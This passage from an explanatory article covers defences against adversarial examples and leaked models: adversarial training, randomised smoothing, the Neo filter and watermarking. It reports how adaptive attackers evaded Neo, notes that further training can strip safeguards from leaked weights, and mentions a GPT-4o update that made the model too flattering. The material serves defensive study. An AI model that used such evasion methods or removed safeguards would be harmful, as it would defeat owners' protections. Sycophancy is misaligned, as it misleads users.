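which gives the slice (0.6, 0.5) the same score, 0.4. The worst perturbation now lowers the score by only 0.3, so the output stays "voice", even if the attacker knows every parameter.

The new detector makes less use of hiss, so it makes some mistakes that the original avoids. For a loud, hissing machine at (0.8, 0.9), the original gives −1.2 and correctly outputs "no voice", while the new one gives 0.4 and wrongly outputs "voice". Real networks show the same trade-off between accuracy on ordinary inputs and resistance to attack. One adversarially trained classifier in the 2018 tests was right about 87% of the time on ordinary images and 47% under attack. This was far from safe, but much better than the broken defences, most of which fell below 10%.

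Training also takes longer, because the program has to construct an attack at every step. The protection may not extend to changes the model wasn't trained on, such as a larger perturbation or an extra sound before the speech starts.

Speech recognisers remain vulnerable too. Even models trained with TransferBreaker, Nafez and colleagues' form of adversarial training, had a word error rate of 57.8% when the attacker had their exact weights.

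### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size will change the output, whatever the attacker knows. The owner runs many copies of each input through the model, each with different random noise added, and outputs the label the model gives most often. A small perturbation can only slightly change how often the model gives each label, so a clear majority is hard to overturn.

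For two labels and normally distributed noise, the guaranteed radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p the probability of the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability to a number of standard deviations. If the owner of the original voice detector adds noise with σ = 0.1 to both measurements, the slice (0.6, 0.5) gets the output "voice" about 71% of the time. This gives R ≈ 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055. No perturbation shorter than that can change the majority, even if the attacker knows the weights and σ.

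This detector is a linear model, and the slice was already exactly 0.055 from the boundary, so smoothing proved how robust the detector is without making it more robust. Deep networks often have irregular boundaries very close to ordinary inputs, and averaging over noise can smooth these out. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 categories whose predictions were correct, with a guaranteed radius of 0.5, on 49% of images. Changing one colour value in a single pixel by half the brightness range is a change of roughly that size.

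The guarantee is weak for sound because a recording contains so many samples. Take a program that decides whether a one-second clip contains a wake word such as "ok google". Suppose the owner adds noise with σ = 0.01, where 1 is the maximum volume, and the program gives the same answer 99.9% of the time. The radius is 0.01 × 3.09 ≈ 0.031. If the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly over 16,000 samples, each can change by

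0.031 / √16,000 ≈ 0.00024

without affecting the answer. That is about 40 times smaller than the noise the owner had to add. To be 99.9% confident that the program really gives the same answer at least 99.9% of the time, the owner would also need about 6,900 runs without a single disagreement.

Full transcripts are harder still, because 100 noisy copies of a sentence may produce 100 slightly different transcripts, with no majority. Olivier and Raj addressed this in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) by cleaning up the noisy copies, aligning their transcripts and voting on each word. Their strongest version withstood every attack they tried with inaudible noise, including attacks designed for this defence, and failed only when the distortion was very high. These test results don't provide a guarantee like the one for a single label.

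### Replacing a leaked model

After a leak, the owner first has to close the route the thief used, or the replacement may leak too. If the leaked model makes important decisions, the owner may also withdraw it while preparing a new one. A payment company, for example, might send more payments to human reviewers for a few days.

Training a replacement on new data can be very expensive or impossible. Shan and colleagues give the example of HAM10000, a set of 10,015 skin lesion images that took 20 years to collect. Most owners would have to reuse the old data, and the new model would then probably share many of the old one's weaknesses.

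Before putting a replacement model into service, the owner can make adversarial examples on the leaked model and check how many also fool the new one. The test should include examples that push well past the leaked model's decision boundary, because these are more likely to transfer. A replacement that fails the test isn't ready for use, even if it is accurate on ordinary inputs.

Retraining the fraud-screening tree on the same payments would probably give almost the same thresholds. The company could instead change them deliberately, for example by lowering the €900 limit to €800. It could also look for an unusual number of payments just under €900, since people using the leaked tree would have reason to choose those amounts.

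### Filtering attacks made on the old version

Shan and colleagues built a system called Neo that uses a similar clue for neural networks. An attack made on the leaked version usually fits that version better than its replacement. Neo therefore runs each input through both models and compares their losses for the label the new model chose:

Δ = L(new model) − L(leaked model)

If the leaked model gives the attacker's target label a probability of 99.9% and the new model gives it 70%, the losses are 0.001 and 0.357, so Δ is about 0.36. A benign input might get 95% from the leaked model and 94% from the new one, for a Δ of about 0.01. Neo blocks inputs with a Δ above a threshold that the owner sets using known benign inputs.

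Neo adds unrelated pictures to the training data for each label to make the versions differ more. For example, one version might learn to label some stop signs as "cat", and the next might learn that label for a different set of pictures. The added pictures reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point.

In tests on four image-recognition tasks, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks made on a single leaked version, while wrongly blocking 5% of legitimate inputs. With the threshold set to block only 1% of legitimate inputs, it still caught at least 98.9%. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, real attacks make up only about 2% of blocked inputs at the 5% false-alarm rate, and about 9% at the 1% rate.

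An attacker who steals several versions can look for perturbations that fool all of them, but these fit each version less closely. After seven leaks, the filter caught 81% of such attacks on one dataset. Shan and colleagues counted a model as recovered if at most 20% of attacks succeeded, and by this measure Neo withstood between 7 and 11 leaks on average. Methods that train versions to prevent transfer withstood fewer than two.

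The researchers also tested attackers who knew how Neo worked. One attack tried to make Δ smaller by moving away from the input that best fooled the leaked model. It fooled the new model less than 36% of the time and evaded the filter in 37% of those cases, so fewer than about 13% of attempts succeeded. The most effective attack made new local versions from the stolen ones and reduced the number of leaks Neo could withstand by up to 1.7.

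Neo still depends on the new version staying secret, so it doesn't satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle. It restores some of the protection that the leak removed, but becomes weaker with every further leak. The owner must also keep running all the leaked versions, which increased the time per image from 13 to 91 milliseconds after seven leaks on the largest dataset. For a large language model, this would take a lot of extra computation. A speech recogniser could perhaps use the CTC loss in the same way, but Shan and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

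Other checks outside the model work regardless of which version leaked. A bank can verify an applicant's income with the employer, and a voice assistant can ask for confirmation before it opens a door. These checks make a wrong output less harmful, even if the attacker has found a perturbation that works perfectly.

### Tracing copies with a watermark

OWASP includes watermarking among its controls for model leaks. An owner can hide a mark in the weights, or train the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs. With the second method, the owner can test a suspected copy without access to its weights. Suppose an image classifier has ten labels, and the owner has taught it a secret wrong label for each of 20 strange pictures. If a competitor's service gives the secret label for 18 of them, random guessing would produce that result less than once in a quadrillion tries.

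If each customer gets a copy with a different mark, the owner can also tell whose copy leaked. This may discourage careless sharing and help in court. But a mark doesn't stop anyone from using the model, and further training or quantisation may damage the mark. It is also little help against someone who prepares adversarial examples in private, because the finished examples don't carry the mark.

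### Why owners can't recall copies

A weight file is a list of numbers that ordinary software can run without contacting the owner. Deleting one copy has no effect on the others, and a court order reaches only the people and websites the owner can identify.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. When an update made GPT-4o too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI switched its service back to an earlier version. It can't do that for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Developers can't roll back copies of leaked weights either.

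If the owner fixes a dangerous flaw after a leak, the fix doesn't reach the leaked copies, and people can keep using them unchanged. They can also train the copies further. Casper and colleagues say that enough training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this slow and expensive.
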